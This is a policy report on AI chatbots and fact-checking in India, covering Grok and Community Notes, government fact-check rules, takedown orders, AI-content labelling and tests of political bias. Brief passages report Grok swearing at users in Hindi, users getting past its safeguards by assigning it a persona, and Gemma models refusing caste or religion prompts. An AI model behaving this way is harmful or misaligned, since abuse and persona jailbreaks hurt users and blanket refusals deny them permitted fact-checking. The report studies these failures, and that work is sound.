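On the same two days, Grok also gave answers that drew on professional fact-checking. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted how often Grok mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's Persian fact-checking service. Mentions rose from three on 27 February to 147 on 28 February and 214 on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total for the war had reached 560, in 17 languages. Many of these replies concerned the Minab school, whose footage Factnameh had begun verifying within hours. ASL19 did not measure accuracy, but the examples suggest that Grok does better once a fact-check exists. The Quint found the same in March 2025, when Grok used one of its articles to reject an old claim that Rahul Gandhi had promised farmers a machine to turn potatoes into gold.

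Fact-checkers can make this more likely by publishing early and in a format that software can read. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. Blocking may protect a newsroom's work from unpaid use, but it can keep its corrections out of chatbot answers.

### Fewer people writing notes

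Grok may also be weakening another of its sources, Community Notes. In DFRLab's airport example, Grok began citing the Community Note within about a minute of the note's first known sighting. It then used the note 67 times to reject the video, although some later answers still treated the footage as real. If people ask Grok instead of writing and rating notes, it will have fewer such corrections to use.

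Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tested for such an effect in a working paper described by Indicator. They used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to estimate how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below that estimate. Renault and colleagues also observed a large drop in proposed notes but do not claim that Grok caused it.

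The timing suggests that Grok may have played a role, but an extrapolated trend can't be used to separate Grok's effect from that of anything else that changed in spring 2025. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to get a helpful note, after accounting for factors such as popularity and topic. This is evidence against the idea that a Grok reply discourages people from annotating the same post, but Grok could still have made volunteers lose interest in the system as a whole.

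AI programs have since taken over much of the note writing from people. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes on X, according to Indicator. If a program bases a note on the same mistaken news reports that Grok has found, and raters approve it, Grok may cite the note as confirmation.

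## Government fact-checking and orders to remove content

Indian governments publish their own fact-checks and can also order platforms to remove posts, whereas a mistake by Grok or a Community Note leaves the original post online. In 2023 the central government tried to combine the two powers with a rule that would make it legally risky for platforms to keep any post that government fact-checkers had called false. The Bombay High Court struck down the rule in 2024. Official fact-checks and removal orders continue separately, and platforms now have three hours to obey an order instead of 36.

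### The 2023 rule

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act gives platforms safe harbour, which protects them from liability for what users post if they meet certain conditions. Many of these conditions are in the IT Rules, which the government can amend without passing a new law. On 6 April 2023, it added a requirement that platforms make "reasonable efforts" to stop users from posting or sharing anything about "any business of the Central Government" that a government fact check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". According to the Supreme Court of India's *Editors Guild of India Versus Union of India* (2024), a platform that failed to observe the rules would lose safe harbour.

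Even after a platform loses safe harbour, someone must still sue or prosecute it, and a court decides whether it is liable. But a single post earns a platform so little that even a tiny risk of a case is a reason to delete it. Suppose a post earns 10 rupees in advertising, and keeping it after a "misleading" label carries a one in 10,000 chance of a case costing a million rupees. The expected cost is 100 rupees, so the platform gains by deleting the post even if its lawyers think the post is accurate. Keeping it would be profitable only if the chance of a case were below one in 100,000.

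Darius Khambata, a lawyer for the challengers, similarly argued to the Supreme Court that no platform had contested the rule because deleting posts was commercially simpler. The government cited the platforms' lack of complaints in the rule's favour. The challengers were people whose work might be removed: the comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines.

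### Kunal Kamra v. Union of India

While the case was in progress, the government promised not to name a fact check unit, so the rule could not operate. On 31 January 2024 the two judges disagreed. Justice Gautam Patel found the rule unconstitutional, while Justice Neela Gokhale found it valid within certain limits. The case then went to a third judge, Atul Chandurkar, who on 11 March declined to suspend the rule while he considered it.

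On 20 March the government gave the role to the fact check unit of the Press Information Bureau, its press office. The Supreme Court suspended that decision the next day, a few weeks before the general election. Chandurkar sided with Patel on 20 September, and the High Court formally struck down the rule six days later. Gokhale sat on the bench that issued the final judgment, *Kunal Kamra Versus Union of India*, which applied the majority view she had opposed.

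One dispute was over the words "fake", "false" and "misleading", which the rule did not define. Gupta (2024) notes in *Judgment Matrix*, a comparison of the three opinions, that Gokhale thought their ordinary meanings were clear. Patel called "misleading" entirely subjective. Suppose a post says the central government has cut funding for school lunches, when the budget has risen by 2% and food prices by 5%. The post is false in rupees, but the money buys about 3% less food. A ministry could call the post misleading, and an economist could say the same of the ministry's denial. Better evidence would not settle this, because both sides already agree on the figures.

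The judges also disagreed about whether the state may restrict speech for being false. Article 19(2) of the constitution lists the permitted grounds for restricting speech, such as public order and defamation, and falsehood is not among them. Chandurkar agreed with Patel that the guarantee of free speech contains no "right to the truth" for the state to enforce, according to Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment*. Gokhale read the rule to mean that a platform would lose safe harbour only if a post also fell under one of the permitted grounds. That reading makes the rule much less dangerous and much less useful, since the government could already act against such posts.

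Chandurkar objected on equality grounds that the rule applied to a claim online but not to the same claim in a newspaper. Gokhale thought the wider reach of digital platforms justified the difference, which is plausible for a rumour that can reach millions of people overnight. The choice of whom to protect is harder to justify, because the rule covered false claims about the central government but not about state governments, opposition parties or private citizens, who have less power to reply.

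Chandurkar's most far-reaching objection was that the fact check unit would be "the arbiter in its own cause". Gokhale did not accept that officials are biased merely because the government appoints them. Chandurkar replied that the right to go to court afterwards was not a sufficient safeguard, citing a 1969 case in which an official who was a candidate also sat on the selection board. The government often holds the only complete records of its own business, so any fact-checker would need its help, which is a reason to publish the records rather than give the government the final say. An independent unit would remove the conflict of interest but would still restrict speech under undefined terms.

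### The government's defence and its appeal

The government argued that its existing power to block content, under section 69A of the same Act, was inadequate for dealing with the spread of false news. It also said that platforms would not have to delete a post, only add a disclaimer, and could defend the post in court. Its lawyers promised that the rule would not affect satire, comedy or political opinion.

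The best of these arguments is that platforms could add a disclaimer, which would leave the post available alongside the government's reply. But the rule told platforms to make efforts not to host the content at all. Gokhale had upheld it on the understanding that a disclaimer was enough, and that the rule covered only people who knew a claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Neither limit was in the text, and Chandurkar refused to read them into it. A platform deciding whether to delete a post would have had no guarantee that officials would observe these limits.

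The government appealed in 2025. In *No protection for misinfo* (2025), Agrawal reports the government's argument that the rule applied only to "intentional misinformation". A fact check unit would then have to establish what the person who wrote a post knew, which it can rarely do from the post alone.

On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal before three judges but refused to suspend the High Court's judgment, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*. When lawyers for the challengers asked who would staff the unit, the government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, replied, "When we see it, we know it is fake," as The Wire reported. The High Court had objected to this kind of discretion. Chief Justice Surya Kant wanted clear guidelines but worried about the damage false content could do to the nation. The Supreme Court appears not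 to have made a final decision as of December 2026, so the 2023 rule remains without force.

### Official fact-checks today

The judgment removed the legal threat behind the Press Information Bureau's fact-checks, but the bureau still publishes them. In July 2026 it accused Al Jazeera of misquoting the minister Pralhad Joshi, according to Organiser's *PIB calls out Al Jazeera over misquoted Pralhad Joshi statement* (2026). Organiser is close to the Hindu nationalist movement, so its account is not neutral, but correcting a minister's quotation is normal work for a press office. The Press Information Bureau has also made mistakes about its own government, such as labelling a genuine Intelligence Bureau recruitment notice as fake in December 2020.

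A government fact-checking unit could mislead the public even if all its verdicts were correct, because it chooses which claims to check. Suppose 50 false posts flatter a ministry and 50 attack it. If the unit corrects only the attacks, the false posts left uncorrected all favour the ministry. An audit of the unit's accuracy would not detect this unless it also examined the posts the unit had ignored.

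In late July 2026, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting told every central ministry to set up a "Quick Response Team". Students had been protesting over an alleged leak of the NEET, the entrance exam for medical schools, and demanding the education minister's resignation. In a letter described in Singh's *Secretaries told to check fake news in two hours* (2026), the ministry asked the teams to detect fake content in real time and post a rebuttal of at most 200 words within two hours. Ministries were also to use memes and short videos to gain "algorithmic amplification". By mid-August, the power, agriculture and commerce departments had teams, which verify suspicious posts and coordinate with the Press Information Bureau, according to Senjo's *Govt forms quick response teams to combat fake news on social media* (2026).

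Reports differ on whether the two-hour target runs from when a post appears or from when it is detected. The difference is large because a rumour may circulate for days before a ministry notices it. Either way, the target is far shorter than the three days or so that Indian tiplines took to handle a new claim in 2021. A ministry can meet it when the answer is in its files, as with a false claim about a new tax. But when an exam paper is alleged to have leaked, nobody may know within two hours whether it has, and a team whose job is to post rebuttals has a reason to deny the leak rather than say so.

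The teams also work alongside government publicity. According to Mukherjee (2026), in *Govt Orders Quick Response Teams Against Fake Posts*, Prime Minister Modi had reportedly told ministers to be more active on platforms popular with young people, such as Instagram. On the day news of the letter emerged, the government also told ministries, legislators and party members to promote its ethanol-blended fuel policy on social media. The same account could therefore advertise the fuel and fact-check drivers who complain about it online.

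Tamil Nadu's state government also set up a fact-checking unit in 2023, and Karnataka's announced one the same year. Opponents of the BJP governed both states at the time, so the conflict of interest is not limited to one party. The 2023 rule covered only central government business, so it gave these units no power over safe harbour.

India's Election Commission is formally independent of the government but has a similar conflict of interest. In October 2026 it labelled as "misleading" a post in which the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi criticised the Commission. Since 2025 Gandhi has repeatedly accused it of allowing votes to be stolen. The Commission holds the voter lists and polling records, so it can often refute a false accusation faster than anyone else. But people who think it is hiding something have little reason to trust its verdict. It could instead present the same facts as its reply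 to Gandhi and publish the records behind them, so that fact-checkers could reach their own verdict.

### How much of this is automated

There is little public evidence that software decides any of these official verdicts. The ministry's letter refers to detection "in real time", but its reported instructions cover training staff and writing replies, not particular tools. In *Operation Fake News*, Deshpande reports that the heads of the government's media arms meet regularly to discuss trends in AI-made fakes, but names no software. A few employees could do what the letter describes by searching for their ministry's name.

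Language models could easily take over some of the work, since they can readily write a 200-word rebuttal. But incomplete evidence could lead them to deny true reports. If a model searched only official documents an hour after an exam leak, it might find only an old government statement that the exam was secure, and cite it in a fluent denial of the leak. A response team could reduce this risk by including news reports and court records in the search, and by allowing the model to answer "not enough information".

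### Removal orders and the Sahyog portal

Under section 79(3)(b), a platform can lose safe harbour if it fails to promptly remove a post after the government notifies it that the post is being used for an unlawful act. According to DW, officials can invoke any Indian law. A removal order does not depend on a fact-check, because the post may be true, and not all false posts are unlawful.

The other route, section 69A, has a shorter list of grounds, such as national security and public order, and a procedure with more safeguards. Even so, a section 69A order led X to block the account of the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical political party, in India on 21 May 2026. The party was four days old and already had more Instagram followers than the ruling party, according to SFLC.in's *Inherent Flaws in the Procedure for Content Blocking*. Its founder has challenged the order in the Delhi High Court.

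The government sends section 79(3)(b) notices to platforms through Sahyog, a portal run by the home ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre. Public descriptions suggest that officials choose the posts and the software delivers the notices. The Wire reports that the ministry's manuals for the portal make it easy to request bulk deletions with little thought about each one.

Several ministries and police forces can use this power. On 19 May 2026 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) issued a notification that provides for notices to platforms about unlawful information. The Press Information Bureau belongs to the same ministry, so one ministry can now both call a post fake and demand its removal. It would still have to name a law the post broke.

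Meta restricted more than 41,000 items in India between July and December 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier (Singh, 2026, *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*). The total does not show how many were political or how many were false. The same article describes how police in two districts of Uttar Pradesh asked X to remove two videos posted by the journalist Sachin Gupta. One showed a Hindu activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other pilgrims blocking a highway. Police said the highway video promoted violence, but the article mentions no claim that either video was fake.

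Gupta said that police inspectors had sent both notices and that senior officers in the two districts knew nothing about them. The government had tightened the rules on such notices from 15 November 2025. Digital India, a government programme, said the aim was to make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable". Under the new rules, a specially authorised officer of at least the rank of deputy inspector general, several grades above inspector, must approve a police notice. If Gupta's account is right and no such officer approved the notices, they were invalid. X would have had to check for this approval before the deadline.

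X argues that section 79(3)(b) only describes when a platform loses its safe harbour protection, and that officials can issue blocking orders only under section 69A. A platform that ignores a notice risks losing that protection, so in practice the notice works much like an order. The Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge in September 2025, and X appealed.

On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court suspended that appeal and three other cases about Sahyog, including one brought by Kamra, while it considers whether to transfer them all to itself. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* lists the four cases. A single ruling would avoid contradictory decisions from different High Courts. The Bombay High Court adjourned Kamra's Sahyog case indefinitely on 11 September. But the portal itself is not suspended, so officials can keep sending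 notices while the challengers wait. In the dispute over the fact check unit, by contrast, the Supreme Court had suspended the government's power until the High Court could decide.

X is also resisting the portal in Gujarat, where the High Court had directed it to join. On 14 August, X asked the court to change that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

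Sahyog may become more automated. In *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026), the Supreme Court in October 2026 discussed a national database of codes that identify known child abuse images and the web addresses where they appear. It said it expected much more of Sahyog than the portal could currently do. Automated matching suits child abuse images because they are illegal wherever they appear. If officials later added political images to a similar database, software could remove fact-checks that show the images along with the rumours.

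### Rules for AI-made content

In September 2025 a parliamentary committee on communications and information technology adopted a report on fake news. The committee recommended that every print, broadcast and digital news organisation have a fact-checking mechanism and an internal ombudsman. It also wanted heavier penalties and a clearer definition of fake news, because the lack of a clear definition had helped defeat the 2023 rule. It favoured labels on AI-made videos and saw a use for software that flags suspicious content for people to review. Its recommendations do not bind the government.

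Binding rules on AI-made content followed on 10 February 2026 and took effect on 20 February, according to SCC Online (2026). They go further than the ministry's 2024 advisory on AI models. Services that let people create or alter realistic images, audio or video with AI must label the result prominently. They must also embed permanent metadata or another technical record of its origin, with a unique identifier, and must not let users remove the label or the record, as Chambers and Partners explain. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is AI-made and use technical means to check the answer.

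According to Lexplosion, a legal compliance firm, the definition covers content that looks or sounds real but excludes routine editing in good faith. A politician's genuine speech dubbed with a cloned voice would need a label. The definition does not cover text or old images with false new captions, so the Khartoum footage passed off as Pakistan would not need a label.

Labels may also disappear because people often spread videos by recording a screen, which creates a new file without the original metadata. A visible label may remain in the recording, but a sender can crop it out. Makers of hostile deepfakes can also use software that adds no label. Platforms would then have to rely on deepfake detectors.

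### Three hours to decide

The same amendment shortened the deadlines for removing content, whether or not it is AI-generated. The table uses figures from *IT Act & Rules*, a set of questions and answers from the IT ministry (MeitY).

| What the platform must do | Old deadline | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey a removal order from a court or the government | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Act on complaints about nudity, sexual content or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
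| Settle other complaints that ask for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |

The three-hour limit was not in the draft that the ministry published for comment in October 2025, according to TelecomLive's *Social media firms must remove ‘unlawful, hurtful’ content within three hours*. There is a good case for speed when a video incites a mob or someone shares intimate images without consent. The case is weaker for a disputed claim about a minister, where a day's delay does less harm and it may be unclear whether the order is lawful.

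Meta's 41,000 restrictions in six months average about nine an hour. If each took half an hour to review, Meta would need about five reviewers on duty at any time, or about 20 full-time staff. A company of its size can easily afford that, so the total volume alone does not make automation necessary.

Staffing for many languages and for sudden surges is harder. Under the old 36-hour deadline, an order about a Telugu post that arrived at midnight could wait until a Telugu speaker came to work. The three-hour deadline requires one to be available at all hours. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes about four people working 40 hours each, so ten languages would need about 42 people, even if some languages had only one order a day. In May 2025, India told X to block about 8,000 accounts. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 4,000 hours, or 111 people working without a break for 36 hours.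 Finishing in three hours would take more than 1,300 people.

The simplest way to meet the deadline is to obey every order that comes from a recognised official address. This requires no AI, only a program that hides whatever the order lists. It is also legally safer for a platform. Lexplosion's summary indicates that removing content in line with the rules does not make a platform lose its safe harbour, while missing a deadline might. No published figures appear to show how often platforms obey orders without human review.

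Platforms can also use automation to find content before any order arrives. The 2026 rules require them to use automated tools against illegal or deceptive AI content, according to The Pioneer's *Govt tightens AI rules, cuts social media takedown time*. If few uploads are illegal, these tools have the same base-rate problem as HiFACTMix. Platforms could send uncertain cases to reviewers, but the reviewers will have less time for those cases if they must also answer government orders within three hours.

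### Telling the person who posted

Users can get an automated or hasty removal corrected only if they know what happened and why. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) explains that the rules don't require anyone to tell them about a removal order. The newspaper reported that in October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court held that when the government orders a platform to take down or block a channel or page, the user must also receive notice. The court considered this essential to natural justice, the principle that people should have a fair chance to answer a case against them.

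Users who find out that their account or page has been blocked can challenge the block in court, as other recent cases show. On 31 July 2026 the Kerala High Court ordered Meta to restore the Facebook account of the journalist N. Madhavan Kutty. It held that authorities can seek the removal of particular posts but cannot block a whole account because some of its posts are objectionable, according to Bar and Bench's *Social media account can't be blocked because some posts are objectionable*. In September Meta told the Delhi High Court that it had blocked the page of Ruhullah Mehdi, a member of parliament from Srinagar, after a notice from a law enforcement agency. Mehdi argues that the block prevents him from communicating with constituents.

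Both men had to go to court, which few users can afford to do over a deleted post. High Courts in other states also don't have to follow the Punjab and Haryana ruling. Even where it applies, a platform may have only three hours to act, so the user will probably receive the notice after the post has been removed. If the post was about an election the next day, a successful appeal a month later would restore it only after people had voted.

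## Chatbot answers about Indian politicians and tests of neutrality

Indian officials have objected to answers from companies' own chatbots as well as to users' posts. Answers to questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi led to disputes over Google's Gemini in 2024 and Grok in 2025. Neither dispute established whether the chatbot was biased, because critics relied on a handful of screenshots. Researchers have since tested language models for party, religious and caste bias in India, but almost none of the tests measure the models' verdicts on political claims.

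### Gemini's answer about Modi

In February 2024, an X user compared Gemini's answers on whether Modi, the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Donald Trump were fascists. According to Scroll.in's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply* (2024), Gemini replied that critics had accused Modi of policies that some experts would call fascist, citing the BJP's Hindu nationalism, a crackdown on dissent and violence against religious minorities. It called the question about Zelenskyy "complex and highly contested" and answered the one about Trump only by suggesting a Google search. The Reuters Institute's account names the Chinese leader Xi Jinping instead of Zelenskyy.

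Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, said that Gemini's answer about Modi violated rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules and several provisions of criminal law. The rule lists what platforms must stop their users from posting, so it does not clearly apply to a chatbot's own answer. Waghre (2025), in *X in India*, notes that Chandrasekhar did not specify how Gemini had broken the rule, and that he had made the same accusation against Google's Bard chatbot in November 2023.

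Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini might be unreliable on political topics. A few weeks later it limited the election questions Gemini would answer, including in India.

Asking a chatbot the same question about several leaders is a sensible test of equal treatment, but it needs more than one answer per leader. The technology policy expert Pranesh Prakash pointed out that a language model can give opposite answers to the same question at different times. If a chatbot answered directly half the time, whoever the question was about, one user in eight would get a direct answer about Modi but not about either of the other two leaders. But the reply about Trump looks like a standard refusal to discuss American elections. Google may have had a safeguard for American politicians that it had not yet extended to Indian ones. Its new limits made the treatment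 more equal, but they could also stop Gemini from helping a voter check an election rumour.

### The March 2024 advisory

On 1 March 2024 the IT ministry issued an advisory requiring platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any "under-testing / unreliable" AI model, according to the text quoted by LatestLY. Platforms also had to warn users about unreliable output, prevent bias and report back to the ministry. Every language model is unreliable to some degree, so the permission requirement could have covered them all. Ministers soon said the advisory was meant only for large platforms.

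A revised advisory on 15 March dropped the permission requirement and the report. It kept the warnings and the clause against "bias or discrimination". The law firm AZB & Partners notes in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) that neither version defined these terms. The firm considers the advisory non-binding, as did the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. Nachiappan, in *India’s Nimble AI Approach* (2024), treats the reversal as a sign of flexible policy, while Waghre attributes it to widespread criticism. The timing suggests that the Gemini dispute prompted the advisory, but AZB & Partners links it to earlier discussions about a planned digital law.

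A ban on bias that doesn't define bias gives a company little guidance. If two leaders have different records, accurate answers about them would differ, and the difference would invite a complaint. The safest response for the company is to refuse political questions.

### Grok's replies in March 2025

The Grok dispute began when an X user asked the chatbot to list their ten best "mutual" accounts. After the user swore at it for being slow, Grok replied with a list and misogynistic insults in Hindi, according to the BBC's *Why Elon Musk's Grok is kicking up a storm in India* (2025). The reply got two million views, and people began asking Grok about politics.

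When one user asked Grok whether Modi or the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi was more honest, it chose Gandhi, citing "public perception trends" and "less baggage on transparency issues" (Kapoor 2025, *Unfiltered with Grok*). When another user asked which politicians it would arrest for spreading communal hatred, Grok named Modi and three other BJP leaders, according to The News Minute's *AI vs BJP*.

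BJP supporters objected, and some asked Grok for lists of "anti-Hindu" accounts, in which it included a comedian who rarely comments directly on politics. Grok also put the influencer Rishi Bagree on a list of top spreaders of fake news. Bagree then posted an apology letter from Grok. According to a Community Note, someone had prompted the chatbot to write the letter, and Grok called it fake, but Bagree linked to a post in which Grok had apologised. The Quint also found two conflicting replies about Modi's education. In one, Grok wrote that universities had been unable to confirm his degree, and in the other, that he had a BA and an MA.

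Nobody can fact-check an answer to "Who is more honest?", and public perception is evidence only of reputation. Grok's more specific statements were checkable, and some were wrong. It told Kapoor that communal violence had fallen by 7% since 2017, when it had risen. It also gave India's world press freedom rank correctly as 159th in one answer but wrongly as 150th in another. Both mistakes made India's record under Modi look better than it was, even though the answers were hostile to the government. A chatbot's tone is therefore a poor guide to which side its factual errors favour.

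Some of the hostility may have come from the questions. Kapoor had asked for "unfiltered" answers. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok around the world and found that users could get past its safeguards by giving it a persona or a tone to copy. Training data may also have contributed. Nikhil Pahwa, editor of the technology policy site MediaNama, told the BBC that Grok reflects the way people talk on X. Waghre thought its answers mostly leaned away from the right but noted that nobody had done a statistical analysis.

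The government's response was milder than in 2024. An official told Agrawal (*Govt 'in touch with' X over Grok's responses*, 2025) that the ministry had sent no formal notice and wanted to understand why Grok swore in Indian languages, including transliterated Hindi. Another government source thought X was responsible for what Grok wrote, but called this a "personal view" (The Week, *X responsible for Grok generated content Govt source*, 2025). Waghre objects to such informal contacts because they bypass established procedures, and cites a report that users who provoked "inflammatory" answers might face criminal action.

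xAI did not reply to Kapoor, and neither it nor X appears to have announced any change to Grok's political answers. The ministry did send X a formal notice on 2 January 2026, but that one concerned sexualised images, as Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok’s images* (2026) explains. The government later told Parliament that a chatbot's legal protection depends on the functions it performs, according to Outlook India. It is still unclear whether safe harbour covers a chatbot's opinion of a politician.

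### Where bias can enter a fact-checking tool

A tool that avoids opinions and checks only specific claims can still be biased, starting with the choice of claims. If a newsroom checks one party more often, more of the "false" verdicts in its archive will name that party. A model trained on the archive may then use the party's name as a signal that a claim is false.

A record of past verdicts can have a similar effect. In *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), AlDahoul and Zaki gave American political claims to seven commercial models, along with invented profiles of the posters. All seven were more doubtful when the profile listed two earlier posts rated false. This is reasonable if fact-checkers examine everyone equally. If they examine one party's supporters more closely, those supporters will collect more "false" ratings and face more doubt next time, even if their posts are no less accurate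 than other people's.

The evidence can be one-sided too. *You Are What You Read* (2026), a dataset of Hindi political news labelled for bias, includes an article about a challenger's campaign before the Jharkhand state election. The article omits the sitting legislator's response and record, so a system that retrieved only this article would have nothing to check the challenger's accusations against. Some systems have a language model write passages for and against a claim, but in *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) the model refused several times as often when asked to argue one side as the other.

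Partly true claims leave more room for judgement. On the scale that DeVerna and colleagues gave their models, a "half true" claim leaves out "important details", while a "mostly false" one ignores "critical facts". Reasonable people will disagree about which label fits a claim. Whether half-true claims count as true or false can also change which party looks worse. Suppose that, of 100 claims by each party, the first has 10 false and 30 half true, and the second has 20 false and 10 half true. The second party looks worse if half-true claims count as true (20 false claims against 10), but the first looks worse if they count as false (40 against 30).

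Finally, the operator can write instructions that favour one side without naming a party. For example, telling a model to trust official statistics over press reports helps whoever is in office, and a government body that fact-checks its critics has an obvious reason to give that instruction.

### Accusations against fact-checkers

Indian fact-checkers face accusations of partisanship from both directions. BJP supporters accuse Alt News of targeting the right, while Alt News has accused most of Facebook's Indian partners of neglecting misinformation led by the BJP. Alt News co-founder Pratik Sinha has compiled a list of more than 40 sources of fake news and says most support right-wing views. Alt News responds to charges of bias by saying it monitors pages on both sides that have posted misinformation before. This is a fair start, but staff still choose which posts to check, so the list could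 reflect their choices, a real difference between the two sides, or both.

Fact-checkers also face legal pressure. In June 2022 Delhi Police arrested Alt News's other co-founder, Mohammed Zubair, for allegedly hurting religious sentiments. An anonymous Twitter user had complained about his satirical 2018 tweet of a screenshot from a 1983 comedy film. Journalists' organisations and opposition politicians saw the arrest as revenge for his work, including helping draw attention to BJP figures' remarks about the Prophet Muhammad. The Supreme Court ordered his release on bail that July.

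The tweet was not a fact-check, so the case did not test the accuracy of anything Alt News had published. But an arrest like this could discourage other fact-checkers from examining claims by the governing party or about religion. Their archives would then contain fewer such claims, as would any training data drawn from them.

### Tests of party, religious and caste bias

*Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the only published study that tests language models for bias between Indian parties. The researchers, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, gave six models pairs of English sentences that differed only in the name of a party or leader. The models had to choose the more plausible sentence. Topics ranged from "personal integrity" to rigging national elections. The researchers varied the order of the names and asked each question three times.

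The models chose the BJP most often for both good and bad descriptions, ahead of Congress and the Communist Party of India (Marxist). This could reflect how much text about the BJP was in their training data. Over 70% of the associations for Atal Bihari Vajpayee, a former BJP prime minister, were positive. Modi's were balanced, and those for Indira and Rajiv Gandhi, both former Congress prime ministers, were mostly negative. The American results were far more lopsided, with 600 positive associations for Democrats and 48 for Republicans.

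Kumar and colleagues also report "bias rates" of over 91% for every model, but these count any prompt on which the model never refused to choose, so a model that always chose at random would score 100%. Forced choices are also a weak guide to fact-checking, where a model can examine evidence and answer that there is not enough.

More studies cover caste and religion. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses questions about people in short passages, hinting at a person's caste without stating it. When the passage did not contain the answer, the open-weight models had an average caste bias score of 0.60, where 0 means no bias. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. When the passage did contain the answer, scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. Good evidence may therefore reduce caste bias as well as factual errors, though the questions were not about politicians' claims.

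*IndiCASA* (2025) found lower scores for religion than for most other kinds of bias. However, Google's Gemma models often refused prompts that mentioned caste or religion. Refusing avoids a stereotyped answer, but a fact-checker that did so could not check anti-Muslim rumours like those in the Jharkhand village's WhatsApp groups.

Models also tend to be more biased in Indian languages than in English. In *BharatBBQ* (2025), Gemma's bias score rose from 0.025 in English to 0.15 in Bengali, and Sarvam had the highest scores in Indian languages despite being trained on them. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) found a similar gap between English and Indian languages in six open models. Their average score in Hinglish was close to their average in English, but the spread of scores was more like that in Indian languages. An average alone could therefore make a model look safer in Hinglish than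 it is.

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, measured political slant in 16 languages, including Hindi but no other major Indian language. They asked 11 models to write passages for, against and neutrally about 14 topics, such as immigration. A small classifier, trained on each model's own arguments for and against, then placed the neutral passages on a scale between the two. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell, and the choice of model for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer could not fix the problem with one correction for Hindi. Systematic variation was only 12% of all variation. The rest came mostly from the wording of the prompt, which is another reason to distrust single screenshots. They used only one set of translations, so some of the apparent effect of language may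 come from particular word choices.

### One checker, two parties

None of these studies compares a fact-checker's errors on claims by different Indian parties. Such a comparison would require choosing a definition of equal treatment, and several reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose two parties make 1,000 claims each, and 10% of party A's claims and 20% of party B's are false. A checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones for both parties.

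| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 200 |
| True claims | 900 | 800 |
| False claims flagged | 80 | 160 |
| True claims flagged | 90 | 80 |
| All flags | 170 | 240 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 53% | 33% |

Both parties can complain even though the error rates are equal. More than half of the flags on Party A's claims are wrong, compared with a third for Party B, but the checker flags Party B 41% more often. Neither figure shows that the checker treats the parties' names differently.

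Adjusting the checker to equalise the flags would make it flag more true claims. It would need to add 70 flags for party A to reach 240. Even if those caught all 20 remaining false claims, the other 50 would be on true claims, and 58% of party A's flags would be wrong.

The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *b* be a party's base rate, *s* the share of false claims the checker catches and *f* the share of true claims it wrongly flags. The share of all claims it flags is

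*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*b*.

For any checker better than guessing, *s* is larger than *f*, so equal error rates mean more flags for the party with more false claims. If the flags are instead equal in number and equally reliable, the error rates differ. For example, with 170 flags for each party, 80 of them correct, the checker catches 80% of party A's false claims but only 40% of party B's. Even a perfect checker would flag 100 claims by party A and 200 by party B.

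Equal numbers of flags are therefore a poor goal unless the parties make false claims equally often. For public labels, the most important figure is probably the share of each party's true claims that the checker flags as false, since these errors harm people who told the truth. Lowering that share for both parties also makes the flags more reliable. If it fell from 10% to 1%, only about 10% of party A's flags and 5% of party B's would be wrong.

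The parties would still dispute the base rates. Party B could argue that 20% of its claims are "false" only because hostile fact-checkers chose and labelled them. An auditor would need a random sample of each party's claims and judges both sides accept.

### A practical audit

An auditor could begin with pairs of claims that differ only in the party's name. Swapping the party in a real claim can affect whether it is true, so the auditor has to change the evidence to match. For example, the auditor could write that a Congress government had stopped free school lunches, and attach an invented order suspending them for one week. A second version would name the BJP instead in both the claim and the order, so the correct verdict would be the same.

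Some verdicts will differ by chance, so the auditor should repeat each test and try changing irrelevant details. AlDahoul and Zaki changed favourite colours and star signs in this way when they tested whether models doubted people in lower-status jobs. None of the seven commercial models did. Suppose a party audit of 1,000 pairs found 30 with a harsher verdict on Congress, 10 with a harsher verdict on the BJP and the rest with matching verdicts. If the checker were neutral, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one in 450 audits.

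Each pair also needs parallel versions in the languages people use, such as English, Hindi in Devanagari, Hinglish and Tamil. Native speakers should check that the translations are equally strong, and the auditor should report results by both topic and language. A checker could treat the parties equally in English but still misread a regional party's abbreviation in Tamil.

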